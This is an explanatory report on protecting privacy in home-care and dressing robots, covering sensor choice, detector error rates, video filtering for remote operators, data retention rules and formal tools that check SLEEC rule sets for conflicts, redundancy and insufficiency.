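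None of the requirements printed in the paper mentions privacy or being undressed, and neither is among the researchers' six categories. The full list is public, so developers can search it for both before reusing it. The method makes such gaps likely because the analysts asked how people might make mistakes and how the robot might depart from its intended behaviour. A robot that puts a shirt on a woman gently, correctly and on time in front of an uncovered window is still behaving as intended. To find that problem, the analysts would also have to ask at each step who can see her when everything goes to plan.

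## Limiting what the robot sees, sends and stores

Before the robot can apply the curtains rule, it has to find out whether the user is dressed, and the obvious way is to point a camera at her. A rule meant to stop neighbours from seeing her undressed therefore gives developers a reason to film her every morning. Other sensors create the same problem. A microphone used to detect crying also picks up her phone calls, and a sensor used to check whether she is responsive has to monitor her while she sleeps.

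People may end up seeing the pictures a robot stores, which matters to users who don't mind a camera as long as nobody looks at its pictures. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Roomba vacuum cleaner that took images of a person in a toilet. It was a test model whose users had agreed to data collection, but contractors who labelled the images shared them online.

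### What each sensor reveals and detects

Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 62 people for *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, and 77% picked colour pictures as a threat to privacy. Participants more often thought that depth pictures, which record the distance to each point instead of its colour, protected privacy. They also preferred a camera that takes coarse pictures to software that blurs sharp ones afterwards.

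In a second survey, 149 people looked at pictures from a robot approaching a face, a passport, a credit card or a private chat, and chose the resolution at which the private content disappeared. For pictures taken from more than 3 metres away, the most common choice was 32 by 32 pixels. At less than half a metre, choices shifted to 16 by 16 and 8 by 8. This is a problem for a dressing robot, which works within arm's length and needs its best view there, for example to see a thumb caught in a cuff. The participants were about 27 years old on average and saw no undressed bodies, so the exact figures may not apply to care.

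Depth cameras also cope better with changes in room lighting, according to *RGB-D Cameras and Brain–Computer Interfaces for Human Activity Recognition*. A depth image hides a scar or the print on a letter, but it still shows that someone is sitting on the toilet. For falls, *Fall detection and pre-impact prediction technologies in older adults* finds that camera and depth systems often match wearable sensors in controlled rooms, but that poor light, furniture and other people make them less accurate.

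Radar sends out radio waves and detects movement from the reflections. *Real-Time Fall Detection in Indoor Environments Using FMCW Radar* cites a system that reached about 96% accuracy on more than 700 recordings from three bathrooms and two other indoor spaces. Radar works in low light and makes no identifying pictures, according to *Non-Contact Fall Detection System Using 4D Imaging Radar for Elderly Safety*. It can also detect people through walls, which helps to find someone who has fallen behind a locked door but could also let a robot in the hall follow a visitor's movements in the bathroom. Interference can cause false alarms, according to *Wearable Fall Detection System with Real-Time Localization and Notification Capabilities*.

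*The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* reports that wearable sensors distinguished simulated falls from everyday movements with 95 to 100% accuracy. However, most developers tested their devices on healthy volunteers who fell on purpose, and a person with dementia who slides slowly off a chair may produce different readings. Many older people also forget to wear the device, according to *Real-Time Vision-Based Fall Detection Systems for the Elderly*.

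*Research of Fall Detection and Fall Prevention Technologies* finds high false-alarm rates in real use, despite encouraging laboratory results. One reason is that falls are rare. A detector that assesses 200 movements a day and mistakes one for a fall is right 99.5% of the time, but it raises a false alarm every day for someone who may fall twice a year.

When a robot asks a question, the answer reveals only what the user chooses to say, although the robot needs a microphone to hear it. ABC News describes a robot in New Hampshire that asks Brian Marquis whether he wants to exercise, so it does not have to judge his mood from his face.

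| Method | What it reveals | Main weakness in detecting falls | Can it detect undress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Face, body, papers and room | Poor light, furniture, other people | Yes, with unknown accuracy |
| Depth camera | Posture, body shape and room layout | Furniture and other people | Doubtful, because tight clothes and skin have similar shapes |
| Radar | Movement and position, possibly through walls | False alarms from interference | Not from movement alone |
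| Wearable | Movement, and often pulse and sleep | The user may not be wearing it | No |
| Asking | What the user says | She may be unable to answer | Yes, if she understands and is aware of it |

The methods can work in sequence. If a watch or radar detects a possible fall, the robot asks the user whether she is all right and turns on its camera only if she does not answer. It then films one person for a minute instead of the whole household all day.

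The less revealing sensors are little help in detecting undress, and there is no good figure for how accurately a camera would detect it. Townsend and colleagues set aside many questions of feasibility in their proof of concept. Assadi and Inverardi calculate how dressed someone is from a list of garments, but the robot must still identify those garments. The closest existing tools are probably the filters that websites use to detect pornography, but their training pictures are unlikely to include many old women getting dressed.

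A dressing robot can infer whether the user is undressed from its own actions instead of analysing a picture. If it has taken off her nightdress and has not yet put a shirt on her, it can register her as undressed. This fails if she undresses by herself, so the robot could treat her as possibly undressed from bedtime until it has finished dressing her or she says that she is dressed. It will sometimes be wrong, but if it asks her instead of refusing her order, she can correct it with a one-word answer.

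### What a 5% error rate does at the window

In a hypothetical example, a robot receives 1,000 requests to open the curtains, and the user is undressed for 100 of them. The robot's undress detector is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not she is dressed.

- Of the 100 requests she makes while undressed, the detector misses 5, and the robot exposes her.
- Of the 900 she makes while dressed, the detector reports undress in 45, and the robot refuses her for no reason.

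The robot refuses 140 of the 1,000 requests, 95 rightly and 45 wrongly. Nearly a third of its refusals are mistakes, even though the detector is right 95% of the time, because the user is dressed for 900 of the requests and undressed for only 100. If she were undressed for only 10, about five in six refusals would be mistakes.

Under the published rule, the robot also opens the curtains when an undressed user is highly distressed, so it needs a second detector to recognize distress. If she is never distressed and this detector gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the robot will open the curtains in about 5 of the 95 cases in which it has correctly registered that she is undressed. The exception is meant to spare her distress, but these false alarms increase the number of times she is exposed from 5 to about 10.

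Most detectors produce a score, and the developers choose the threshold above which the robot treats the user as undressed. With a lower threshold, the robot misses fewer undressed users but mistakes more dressed users for undressed ones. The error rates below are again invented, and the last column ignores the few refusals that a false distress alarm would cancel.

| Threshold | Undressed but missed | Dressed but misjudged | Exposures from misses | Exposures from false distress alarms | Wrong refusals |
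|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 20% | 1 | 5 | 180 |
| Medium | 5% | 5% | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| High | 15% | 1% | 15 | 4 | 9 |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one prevents 10 of the exposures caused by misses and adds 36 wrong refusals. Moving from medium to low prevents only 4 more exposures and adds 135 wrong refusals, or about 34 for each exposure prevented. No undress threshold eliminates the exposures caused by false distress alarms. A user who saw these figures could say how many wrong refusals she would accept to avoid being seen once, which is easier than choosing a threshold.

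If the robot warns the user and asks whether to go ahead, instead of refusing, an error harms her much less. With the low threshold, it would ask her 180 needless questions, one for every five requests she made while dressed. That might still irritate her, but the rule would need no exception for distress, and the detector's misses would expose her only once in 1,000 requests.

Real errors also tend to repeat. A detector that mistakes one woman's pale pyjamas for skin may do so every time she wears them, so a robot with an average error rate of 5% across users could still be wrong most mornings for one of them.

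### Reading distress from faces and voices

For distress, even 5% is probably optimistic. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions and concluded that expressions of the same emotion vary with culture, situation and person. Angry people scowled less than a third of the time, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Software that relied on scowls would miss most anger and sometimes report anger where there was none.

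Fölster, Hess and Werheid found in a 2014 review that people recognise expressions less accurately on older faces than on younger ones, partly because wrinkles and folds can obscure an expression or resemble one. In *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations* (2019), Taati and colleagues tested software that locates points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, often an early step in reading an expression. The software was less accurate for older adults with dementia than for those without. If a program misplaces the corner of the mouth, whatever it infers from the mouth is unreliable.

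Software that recognizes emotion in voices is often trained on recordings of actors. RAVDESS, a widely used collection, has recordings of 24 professional actors, all in their twenties or early thirties. A frightened woman of 85 with a weak voice may sound nothing like them. People with dementia may also call out repeatedly from boredom or habit, or say nothing when they are in pain.

The dressing robot checks both voice and face, which helps if the two checks fail on different occasions. But a stroke can slur someone's speech and make their face droop, which could cause both checks to fail at once.

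A robot that monitors the user continuously also has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it checks for distress once a minute during the half hour she takes to dress, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If every alarm opened a video link, strangers would see her undressed on most mornings for no reason. A doubtful reading justifies asking "Are you all right?" but not opening the link or the curtains.

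For people who cannot answer, carers already have a better source of information, a form called the Disability Distress Assessment Tool. People who know the person use it to describe how she looks and sounds when she is content and when she is distressed. Developers could ask for the same information when they set up the robot, and have it alert a carer to check on her when it notices one of her signs of distress.

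### People who see through the robot

A robot that cannot finish a task alone may need a person to take control, and that person usually needs to see through its cameras. One current example is NEO, a humanoid that 1X sells for housework. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (October 2026) reported that NEO was on sale for about $20,000 and that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. A year earlier, according to Fortune (2025), NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test run with a reporter. A dressing robot might need similar help if a sleeve caught at the person's elbow.

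In *NEO Home Robot*, 1X's launch announcement, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) invite owners to schedule a "1X Expert" for chores the robot does not know. The announcement mentions no limits on what the expert can see, but 1X has described some to journalists. The Jerusalem Post reports that owners decide in an app when an operator may take control and for which tasks, that no operator can take control without the owner's approval, and that software can blur people. Ynetnews' *NEO* adds that owners can define no-go zones, such as bedrooms and bathrooms, which the robot may not enter under remote control. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, acknowledges that security breaches remain possible.

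These controls suit housework better than care. A no-go zone around the bedroom protects someone who only wants the carpet vacuumed, but it would shut the support team out of the room where a dressing robot works. Blurring faces, which 1X promises for anyone who doesn't want to appear, hides little from a team that already knows whose home it is, and it leaves the body visible. Blurring the whole body could also hide a collar tightening around the person's neck.

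Permission is also a problem because the owner holds the app. A son who bought the robot could approve a nine o'clock session without knowing that his mother was dressing late that morning. For a care robot, the owner's approval should only allow an operator to request a link. The robot should then tell the person in front of the camera who wants to look and why, and let them accept or refuse.

Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that Børnich presents privacy as a sliding scale, where the robot can work better if owners give more data. Training software does involve this trade-off, but a woman who cannot dress without help is poorly placed to bargain. She should be able to let an operator free her sleeve without also letting the company keep the video. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports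 that NEO's owners can opt out of some data collection and sharing. The company should not collect any pictures from a bedroom for training unless the user opts in.

Even technology enthusiasts are divided over robots that learn from data in their homes. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports a poll of WhatsApp followers in which 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, 340 called it awful and a total breach of privacy, and only 48 were happy to let 1X train NEO in their homes.

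### Filtering what operators see

Remote operators may not need a clear picture. In *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (Butler, Huang and colleagues, 2015), 18 people used a robot to put three objects into a box within four minutes. Each person worked with a clear view, a view that showed only boxes where the objects stood, and an obscured view. In the obscured view, software merged neighbouring areas of similar colour into flat patches and changed the hues, which removed text and fine detail.

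The operators put about as many objects into the box with the obscured view as with the clear one. The researchers then told them to learn as much as they could about the objects, and the operators pushed things around and brought labels close to the camera. This doubled their scores on a quiz about what was on the table when they had the clear view, but did not raise them significantly with the other two views. The box view was hard to use at first, but operators improved greatly with practice.

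*Video Manipulation Techniques for the Protection of Privacy in Remote Presence Systems* (Hubers, Andrulis and colleagues, 2015) compared filters by showing 140 people videos from a robot in an office. No one could describe the hallway behind a blacked-out doorway, but some people could when the doorway was blurred. However, black patches also drew attention. One participant reported seeing two laptops behind black squares. In a bedroom, a patch that appeared only when the user was undressed would reveal this to the operator, so the filter should be on whenever the video link is on.

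In their other experiment, 30 people drove a robot round a flat to list cleaning supplies. For half of them, the researchers had removed toys, hung a sheet over the bedroom doorway and replaced family photographs with blurred copies to hide the signs that children visited. These operators found 5.33 of the six supplies on average, against 5.13 for the others, and were much less likely to think that children visited. Because the researchers hid the signs by hand, the result shows what a perfect filter could achieve, whereas real software will sometimes miss a toy.

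In both studies, operators could do the task without seeing the hidden details. But a support worker needs to see the arm to free a sleeve, and the skin to judge an injury. Neither study filmed an undressed person. A robot might black out everything except the area around the sleeve, but someone would have to test whether an operator could then work safely.

Choi and colleagues let users write the filter as a rule in temporal logic, such as "whenever a person is in the picture, no face is visible". The software looks for people and faces in each frame of live video and calculates a lower limit on the probability that the video so far has followed the rule. If that limit falls below the user's chosen level, the software hides more objects and recalculates. The videos satisfied their rules at rates of 80 to 97% in different scenarios, and the robots kept working normally.

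A lower limit of this kind falls as the video gets longer, because the software multiplies the limit for each new frame by the limit for the video so far. If the limit were 99.9% for every frame, the guarantee for ten seconds at 30 frames a second would be 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. The actual success rate may be higher, but one missed frame is enough to show a user's body, and an operator could save it with a screenshot. When a user is undressed, a closed shutter is therefore safer than a filter that has to detect her in every frame.

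A robot can also reveal private facts without sending any video. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (Xu and Ayday, 2026) used 120 simulated home scenes to study maps that a robot might send to a remote server. Three types of map let the robot reach its destination every time by equally good routes. But an attacker with a slightly altered map could match it to the right scene in a collection 53% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of map. A diagram of connected spaces revealed more than a map with rescaled coordinates in these scenes but less in a second set, so developers cannot assume that a more abstract map is more private.

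Xu and Ayday found a clearer benefit in withholding the name of the object the robot was looking for. When the robot sent only the area where the object was, it still succeeded 99.5% of the time, while the attacker's score for guessing the type of object fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.077. A server can plan a route to a packet of incontinence pads using only the packet's location.

### What to keep for investigators

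In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box" so that, after an accident, investigators could find out what the robot did and why. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states. In a later paper, they and their colleagues imagine a neighbour who finds an old woman collapsed at home while her robot, which should have called for help, wanders about. Without a record, investigators could not tell whether the robot failed to notice her or noticed her but did not call.

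Written reports are a poor substitute for video of falls. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* describes a study in long-term care in which incident reports and video reviews agreed on the cause of the imbalance 45.5% of the time.

The legal duty of data minimisation is a reason to record less. Developers can satisfy much of both demands by logging the robot's decisions instead of its pictures. An entry for a curtain request might look like this:

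```
08:14:03  request: open curtains
          undressed: no (score 0.31, threshold 0.50)
          clause applied: default
08:14:09  action: curtains opened
```

An investigator could see from the log entry that the robot opened the curtains because the detector's score was below the threshold, but not whether the detector was right. If the user says she was undressed, the investigator has only her statement and the score to go on. A picture would settle the matter, but the robot would have to store pictures of her undressed every day in case she complained. The user should decide whether she wants pictures kept as evidence. If she does, the robot could keep coarse depth pictures for 24 hours, encrypted and without sending them anywhere. If she doesn't, the agency should not hold the missing picture against her when she complains.

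A robot's usage log can reveal private information even if it contains no images. Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Privacy Notice*, which covers a warehouse robot and not the Stretch in New Hampshire, describes usage records that contain no personal information or images. They include how long the robot has operated, how many cases it has picked and how often it has faulted. Similar records from a care robot could show that someone needed help in the toilet four times between one and five in the morning.

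Developers should therefore separate logs by purpose. The support team that Townsend and colleagues describe may periodically check the robot's mechanical condition, which requires fault codes and motor readings but no information about the user. An accident investigator needs the decision log. Any safety records that the EU's Machinery Regulation requires should be stored separately, so the robot can keep them while deleting everything else.

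### Rules for capture, transmission and deletion

The three rules below are written in the SLEEC language, and their time limits are examples. None of the rules depends on detecting whether the user is undressed, so detection errors cannot make them fail.

The first limits capture:

```
when ShutterCheck and not cameraTask
then ShutterClosed within 10 seconds
```

ShutterCheck is a timer event that occurs every ten seconds. The measure "cameraTask" is true only during tasks on a list the user has agreed to, such as helping her dress or checking on her when she does not answer after a possible fall. ShutterClosed occurs when a switch on the shutter confirms that it is closed. The user can see that a physical shutter is covering the camera, but she cannot see whether the robot has turned off its recording software.

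The next limits transmission:

```
when VideoCheck and not videoAgreed
then not SendFrame within 5 seconds
```

SendFrame occurs each time a picture leaves the home. VideoCheck occurs just before a link opens and every five seconds after that, so if the user withdraws her agreement, the pictures stop within five seconds. The measure "videoAgreed" is true if she has just accepted this viewer, or if she is not answering and agreed beforehand that the support team may look at her in that situation. The robot owner's approval does not make it true. For a user who cannot understand the question, the people responsible for her care have to decide in advance what counts as agreement.

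The last concerns deletion:

```
when PictureExpired and not incidentHold
then DeletePicture within 10 minutes
```

"PictureExpired" occurs 24 hours after the robot stores a picture, and "incidentHold" is true if someone has reported an accident or made a complaint that the picture may help to explain. "PictureExpired" has to be the trigger because the robot reads measures such as "incidentHold" only when the trigger occurs. If storing the picture were the trigger, nobody would have reported anything yet, and the robot would delete the picture even if someone reported an incident later.

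DeletePicture must cover every copy, including backups and anything the support team has saved. An inspector can check this by having the robot photograph a numbered card, then searching every place pictures are stored for that picture the next day. Each hold on deletion needs an end date and the name of the person who requested it. Otherwise, one unresolved complaint could keep pictures of an undressed woman on a server for years.

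## Checking the rules against one another

Rules that make sense one at a time can be impossible to follow together. Suppose the transmission rule forbids a robot from sending pictures unless the user has agreed, and another rule requires it to send the support team a picture within ten seconds of a fall. If a user who hasn't agreed falls, the robot breaks the first rule if it sends a picture and the second if it doesn't.

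Anyone who reads those two rules side by side will see the problem, but faults are harder to find in a full rule set. The dressing robot that Feng and colleagues studied has 31 rules, which make 465 pairs, and some faults appear only when three rules combine. Several research groups have therefore written software that searches a rule set for faults before anyone builds the robot.

### Four faults

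Two or more rules conflict when no robot could obey them all. Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes when a dressed user asks, and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request. The robot must then break a rule whenever a dressed user asks. Feng and colleagues call this a vacuous conflict, because the robot can obey both rules only if no dressed user ever asks. A situational conflict arises only after a particular sequence of events, which makes it harder to spot.

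A rule is redundant if the other rules already guarantee what it requires. Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a dressed user's request. Two others require it to signal at once that it will open them, and to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The 30-minute rule then adds nothing. Redundancy does no immediate harm, but it can mislead people who revise the rules later. If someone changes the 20 minutes to 40, the 30-minute rule matters again.

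A rule set is insufficient if it permits behaviour that it was meant to prevent. The rule "open the curtains within 30 minutes unless the user is undressed" is insufficient on its own, because it does not forbid the robot from opening the curtains while the user is undressed.

A rule set is over-restrictive if it forbids something the robot must be able to do. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, but its developers want it to stay for at least 30.

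Let L(R) be the set of all traces (time-ordered lists of events) that satisfy every rule in the set R.

```
r is redundant:                      L(R without r) = L(R)
r is in vacuous conflict:            no trace in L(R) triggers r
R is insufficient for concern c:     some trace in L(R) contains c
R is over-restrictive for purpose p: no trace in L(R) contains p
```

Software can look for conflicts and redundancies using the rules alone. For the other two faults, people have to list concerns (things that must not happen) and purposes (things that must remain possible). If nobody lists "the robot opens the curtains while she is undressed" as a concern, the software will not report that the rules allow it.

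Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) explain in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* that the order of repair also matters. If every fall led to a conflict, no trace in L(R) would contain a fall, and the software would report that the rules never leave a fallen user without help. Developers should therefore remove conflicts first, then fix insufficiency and over-restrictiveness, and remove redundancies last.

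### A fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm

ALMI, the home robot, has one rule for smoke and another for a person on the floor. Calinescu and colleagues label them R2 and R3:

- R2: after a smoke alarm, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes.
- R3: after finding someone on the floor, the robot must call within four minutes, but if the person does not assent, it must not call during that time.

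A man slips in the kitchen while his pasta is cooking. He tells the robot not to call anyone, and a minute later the pan catches fire.

| Minute | What happens | R3 (fall) | R2 (smoke) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot finds him and he refuses help | Forbids a call until minute 4 | Does not apply |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | Still forbids a call | Requires a call by minute 3 |
| 3 | The deadline for the fire call passes | Still forbids a call | Broken if the robot has not called |
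| 4 | The ban ends | Permits a call | Already broken |

Whether the rules conflict depends on when the alarm sounds. If it sounds *s* minutes after the refusal, the robot must call by minute *s* + 2. The ban covers all the available time only if *s* + 2 is no more than 4, so the rules conflict only when the alarm sounds within two minutes of the refusal. After an alarm at minute 3, the robot could keep both rules by waiting until just after minute 4, but that delay could endanger a man lying on the floor of a burning kitchen.

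Calinescu and colleagues give the length of the original ban as four minutes in their list of rules but three in their explanation. The example works with either figure. Even with a three-minute ban, the alarm at minute 1 leaves no time to call, because the ban doesn't end until the deadline at minute 3. But their claim that an alarm at any point in the next three minutes causes the conflict is too broad for either length.

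### The person who cannot answer

R3 has another fault, which arises even without a fire. An unconscious man cannot assent, so the four-minute ban also applies to him, although he needs help most.

Calinescu and colleagues classify this as over-restrictiveness, because the robot exists partly to get help for unresponsive people. They say that no permitted trace includes a call for an unresponsive person, but this is true only of the first four minutes, since nothing forbids a call at minute 5. Someone who has stopped breathing may not survive that delay, yet whether the software reports the fault depends on the wording of the purpose. "The robot can call for an unresponsive person" passes, while "the robot can call for an unresponsive person within four minutes" fails.

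The published repair, R3', deals with both faults in one rule. The robot must still call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor. But if the person is responsive and does not assent, it must not call during the first minute.

The new measure, "userResponsive", limits the ban to people who can answer. To determine its value, the robot might ask "Are you okay?" and use its perception software to check for a response. This part of the fix is clearly right. An unconscious man now falls under the main clause, so the robot must call within four minutes, though it is hard to see why it should be allowed that long.

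Shortening the ban to one minute removes only some of the conflicts. If the man refuses at minute 0 and the alarm sounds at minute 1, the robot can call at any time after minute 1 and up to minute 3. But suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0, giving the robot until minute 2 to call. If the man falls and refuses help at minute 1, before the robot has called, the ban covers all the time that is left. Feng and colleagues count a case with the same structure as a conflict. In their example, the robot has 40 minutes to open the curtains, and ten minutes later another rule forbids it to open them for 30. A robot that called as soon as the alarm sounded would avoid the conflict, but R2 does not require it to call immediately.

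The repair also depends on how often the robot detects that someone is on the floor. If it does so once a minute, each detection starts a new one-minute ban, and together these bans can last as long as the original one.

If the robot registers the fall only once, autonomy suffers instead. Suppose the man falls when there is no fire and says clearly that he wants no call. The ban on calling ends after a minute, so at minute 2 the robot may call emergency support without breaking any rule, even though he has not changed his mind. The original rule protected his refusal for four minutes. The change was meant to prevent a clash with the smoke alarm, but it removes three-quarters of that protection when there is no fire. Anyone who had listed "the robot calls within four minutes despite a responsive person's refusal" as a concern would find the repaired rules insufficient.

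A short ban has some merit, because a man who feels fine at first may feel dizzy a minute later, and his first answer shouldn't bind him or the robot for long. But that is a reason for the robot to ask him again, which R3' does not require.

Calinescu and colleagues also describe how software on the working robot would apply the rule, but their description differs from R3'. The software blocks the call unless the person assents or something more urgent, such as a smoke alarm, takes priority. If the alarm takes priority, nobody needs to shorten the ban. Their description also leaves out responsiveness, so a programmer who followed it instead of the written rule would bring back the fault that affects unconscious people.

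### How ALMI's other reviewers repaired the rule

The professionals who wrote an earlier ALMI rule set made a different repair, which the University of Toronto publishes alongside the original rules. They replaced the fall rule with three others. When the robot finds someone on the floor, it asks about calling for help. If the person does not assent, it must not call emergency services, and it must not inform the caregiver.

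Asking first is an improvement, but the new rules do not require the robot to act on the answer. The deleted rule was the only one that required an emergency call after a fall. A robot that asks a man whether he wants help, hears "yes" and goes back to the pasta now breaks no rule. The bans also have no time limit, and the checking software treats a missing limit as zero, so they apply only at the instant when the robot asks, before anyone could have answered.

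The reviewers could not have found the missing duty by checking their list of purposes, because a purpose only tests whether a call is possible. They could have found it through a concern they had listed, about a robot that fails to call after a fall when the user is occupied and at high risk, but they removed that concern as spurious.

They also found that the rules allowed five minutes for a call after a smoke alarm, although one of their concerns required a call within two. They added a two-minute rule but did not mark the five-minute rule for deletion. The five-minute rule is now redundant, since any robot that meets the shorter deadline also meets the longer one. A later editor who relaxed the two-minute rule might not realise that the five-minute rule existed.

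### An exception for smoke

A more direct repair would keep the four-minute ban and add an exception for smoke:

```
unless smokeAlarmOn then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
```

This works if the alarm is already sounding when the robot finds the man, the case that R3' fails to handle. It doesn't help if he falls before the alarm sounds. The robot reads its measures only when the rule is triggered, so it reads "smokeAlarmOn" at minute 0, finds no smoke and begins a four-minute ban. When the alarm sounds at minute 1, the ban stays in force and the original conflict remains.

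The robot therefore has to check for smoke repeatedly. One way is to replace the single long ban with short ones that a timer renews:

```
when FloorCheck and (not helpCalled)
then CallEmergencySupport within 20 seconds
unless (userResponsive and (not humanAssents) and (not fireCallDue))
then not CallEmergencySupport within 30 seconds
```

FloorCheck first occurs 30 seconds after the robot finds someone on the floor, which gives the robot time to ask, and then every 30 seconds while the person is still there. The measure "helpCalled" becomes true once the robot has called emergency support, and "fireCallDue" is true from when a smoke alarm sounds until the robot has called.

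This rule cannot clash with R2. A ban can start only when no fire call is due, so the last ban starts before the alarm and ends less than 30 seconds after it. That leaves at least 90 seconds for the call. The rule also cannot clash with itself, because the robot must make any required call within 20 seconds, before the next check could start a new ban.

| Case | Original R3 | Published R3' | Timer rule |
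|---|---|---|---|
| He refuses, and the alarm sounds a minute later | Conflict | Robot can call in time | Robot can call in time |
| The alarm sounds, and he falls and refuses a minute later, before the robot has called | Conflict | Conflict | Robot can call in time |
| He is unconscious | No call for four minutes | Call within four minutes | Call within 50 seconds |
| He keeps refusing and there is no fire | No call for four minutes, then the robot may call | No call for one minute, then the robot may call | No call while he refuses |

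The timer rule requires the robot to judge responsiveness and assent twice a minute, and an error at any check could summon an ambulance that he does not want. The robot must also treat a refusal as still in force without repeating the question every 30 seconds, which most people would find maddening. Nothing in the rule stops the robot from calling during the first 30 seconds, before it has asked, so a second rule must forbid this unless a fire call is due.

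The last row of the table may also worry people, because a man who cannot get up but keeps refusing help could lie on the floor all night. The rule forbids only emergency calls, so after a delay he had agreed to, the robot could still tell a carer he had chosen in advance. The carer could then find out whether he is stubborn or confused.

### Comparing rules in pairs

*Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt et al., 2023) presents SLEECVAL, a tool that checks rules two at a time. It translates each rule into tock-CSP, a process notation in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. It then lists the events and measures each rule mentions and skips pairs that share none. For every other pair, it builds a process that does only what both rules allow. The model checker FDR then searches that process for a deadlock, a point at which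 no event can happen and time cannot pass.

One of their examples has a rule that the robot must open the curtains within 3 seconds of a request, and another that it must not open them if the user is undressed. FDR prints this trace:

```
OpenCurtainsRequested → userUndressed.true → tock → tock → tock
```

After three tocks, the first rule requires the curtains to open before any more time passes, but the second forbids opening them. The trace shows developers exactly how the conflict arises, though early users of SLEECVAL asked for clearer messages.

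In a test on nine rules for a dressing robot, SLEECVAL found four conflicting pairs and two redundant ones, and ran all its checks in under 30 seconds. The researchers estimate that checking 100 to 200 rules would take up to tens of minutes, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rules.

*Toolkit for specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes SLEEC-TK, an expanded version that can also compare a robot's design with the rules. The toolkit has been used to process 199 rules from seven rule sets. In the paper's example of a home-care robot, only two rules share any events or measures, so the toolkit checks that one pair and finds a conflict.

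Pairwise checks miss faults that depend on more than two rules. For example, the rule about signalling and the rule about opening the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal together make the 30-minute curtains rule redundant, but neither does so alone.

### Checking the whole set

LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool that Feng and colleagues developed, considers all the rules at once. It translates them into first-order logic, which can express statements about every event or about the existence of an event. The 30-minute curtains rule becomes:

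```
for every request r made while the user is dressed,
there is an opening o such that
r.time ≤ o.time ≤ r.time + 30
```

To find out whether this rule is redundant, the software assumes that a robot breaks it but keeps all the others. In this case, a dressed user asks at minute 0, and the curtains are still closed at minute 30. But the other rules require the robot to signal at minute 0 and open the curtains by minute 20. No trace can satisfy all these statements, so the rule is redundant. The software then works back through the proof and highlights the clauses that produced the contradiction.

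The software tests whether the rules are insufficient by adding a concern to them and looking for a trace that satisfies both. If it finds one, the rules are insufficient, and the trace shows how the unwanted event could happen. To test whether the rules are too restrictive, the software adds a purpose instead, and they fail the test if no trace satisfies both.

Situational conflicts are harder to detect, because the software has to find a history after which every possible future breaks a rule. Feng and colleagues simplify the search by looking for a moment when a rule requires a response that other rules have blocked. Every conflict found this way is real, but the method misses some conflicts that build up through a chain of later events. If it finds no situational conflicts, that is good evidence that the rules have none, but it doesn't prove it.

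The two kinds of tool can also give different results for the same rules. SLEECVAL treats a required response without a time limit as having no deadline, while LEGOS-SLEEC requires it at once. If one rule has the robot finish dressing the user, with no time limit, and another has it finish within two minutes, SLEECVAL reports the first rule as redundant. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the two-minute rule would be redundant instead, because the rule without a limit would require the robot to finish at the instant it started.

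The conflict over the curtains even disappears under their definitions, because a ban without a time limit lasts only an instant. The robot could wait one second after the request, open the curtains while the user is undressed and satisfy both rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues describe a later version of the language that requires a time limit on every ban. Rule writers can avoid the rest of the problem by giving every required response a time limit too.

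### What the checks found in nine systems

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on rule sets for nine systems, including the dressing robot, ALMI, a health monitor and a driverless car. Eight people wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. For each system, one or two people with technical expertise worked with one to four people without it. They reviewed the rules by hand before anyone ran the software, then met its developers to decide which reported faults were real.

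| | Dressing robot | ALMI | All nine systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 31 | 39 | 233 |
| "Unless" clauses | 39 | 8 | 111 |
| Vacuous conflicts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflicts | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Redundancies | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Cases of over-restrictiveness | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cases of insufficiency | 1 | 1 | 38 |
| Reported concerns that participants dismissed | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The real faults in the results add up to 68, although the paper's summary gives 62 and the later paper *LEGOS-SLEEC* gives 40 for the same number of rules. All three figures support the main finding that careful people had missed dozens of faults. Each conflict involved two or three rules and depended on particular values of two or three of the system's 20 to 33 measures, so a reviewer would have had to think of exactly those circumstances to find it.

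Insufficiency was by far the most common fault and the only one to appear in all nine systems. To fix faults, the participants added rules in 60% of their changes and removed rules in only 10%. Rule sets therefore tend to grow as people repair them, and because each new rule can create new conflicts, the checks have to be run again after every change.

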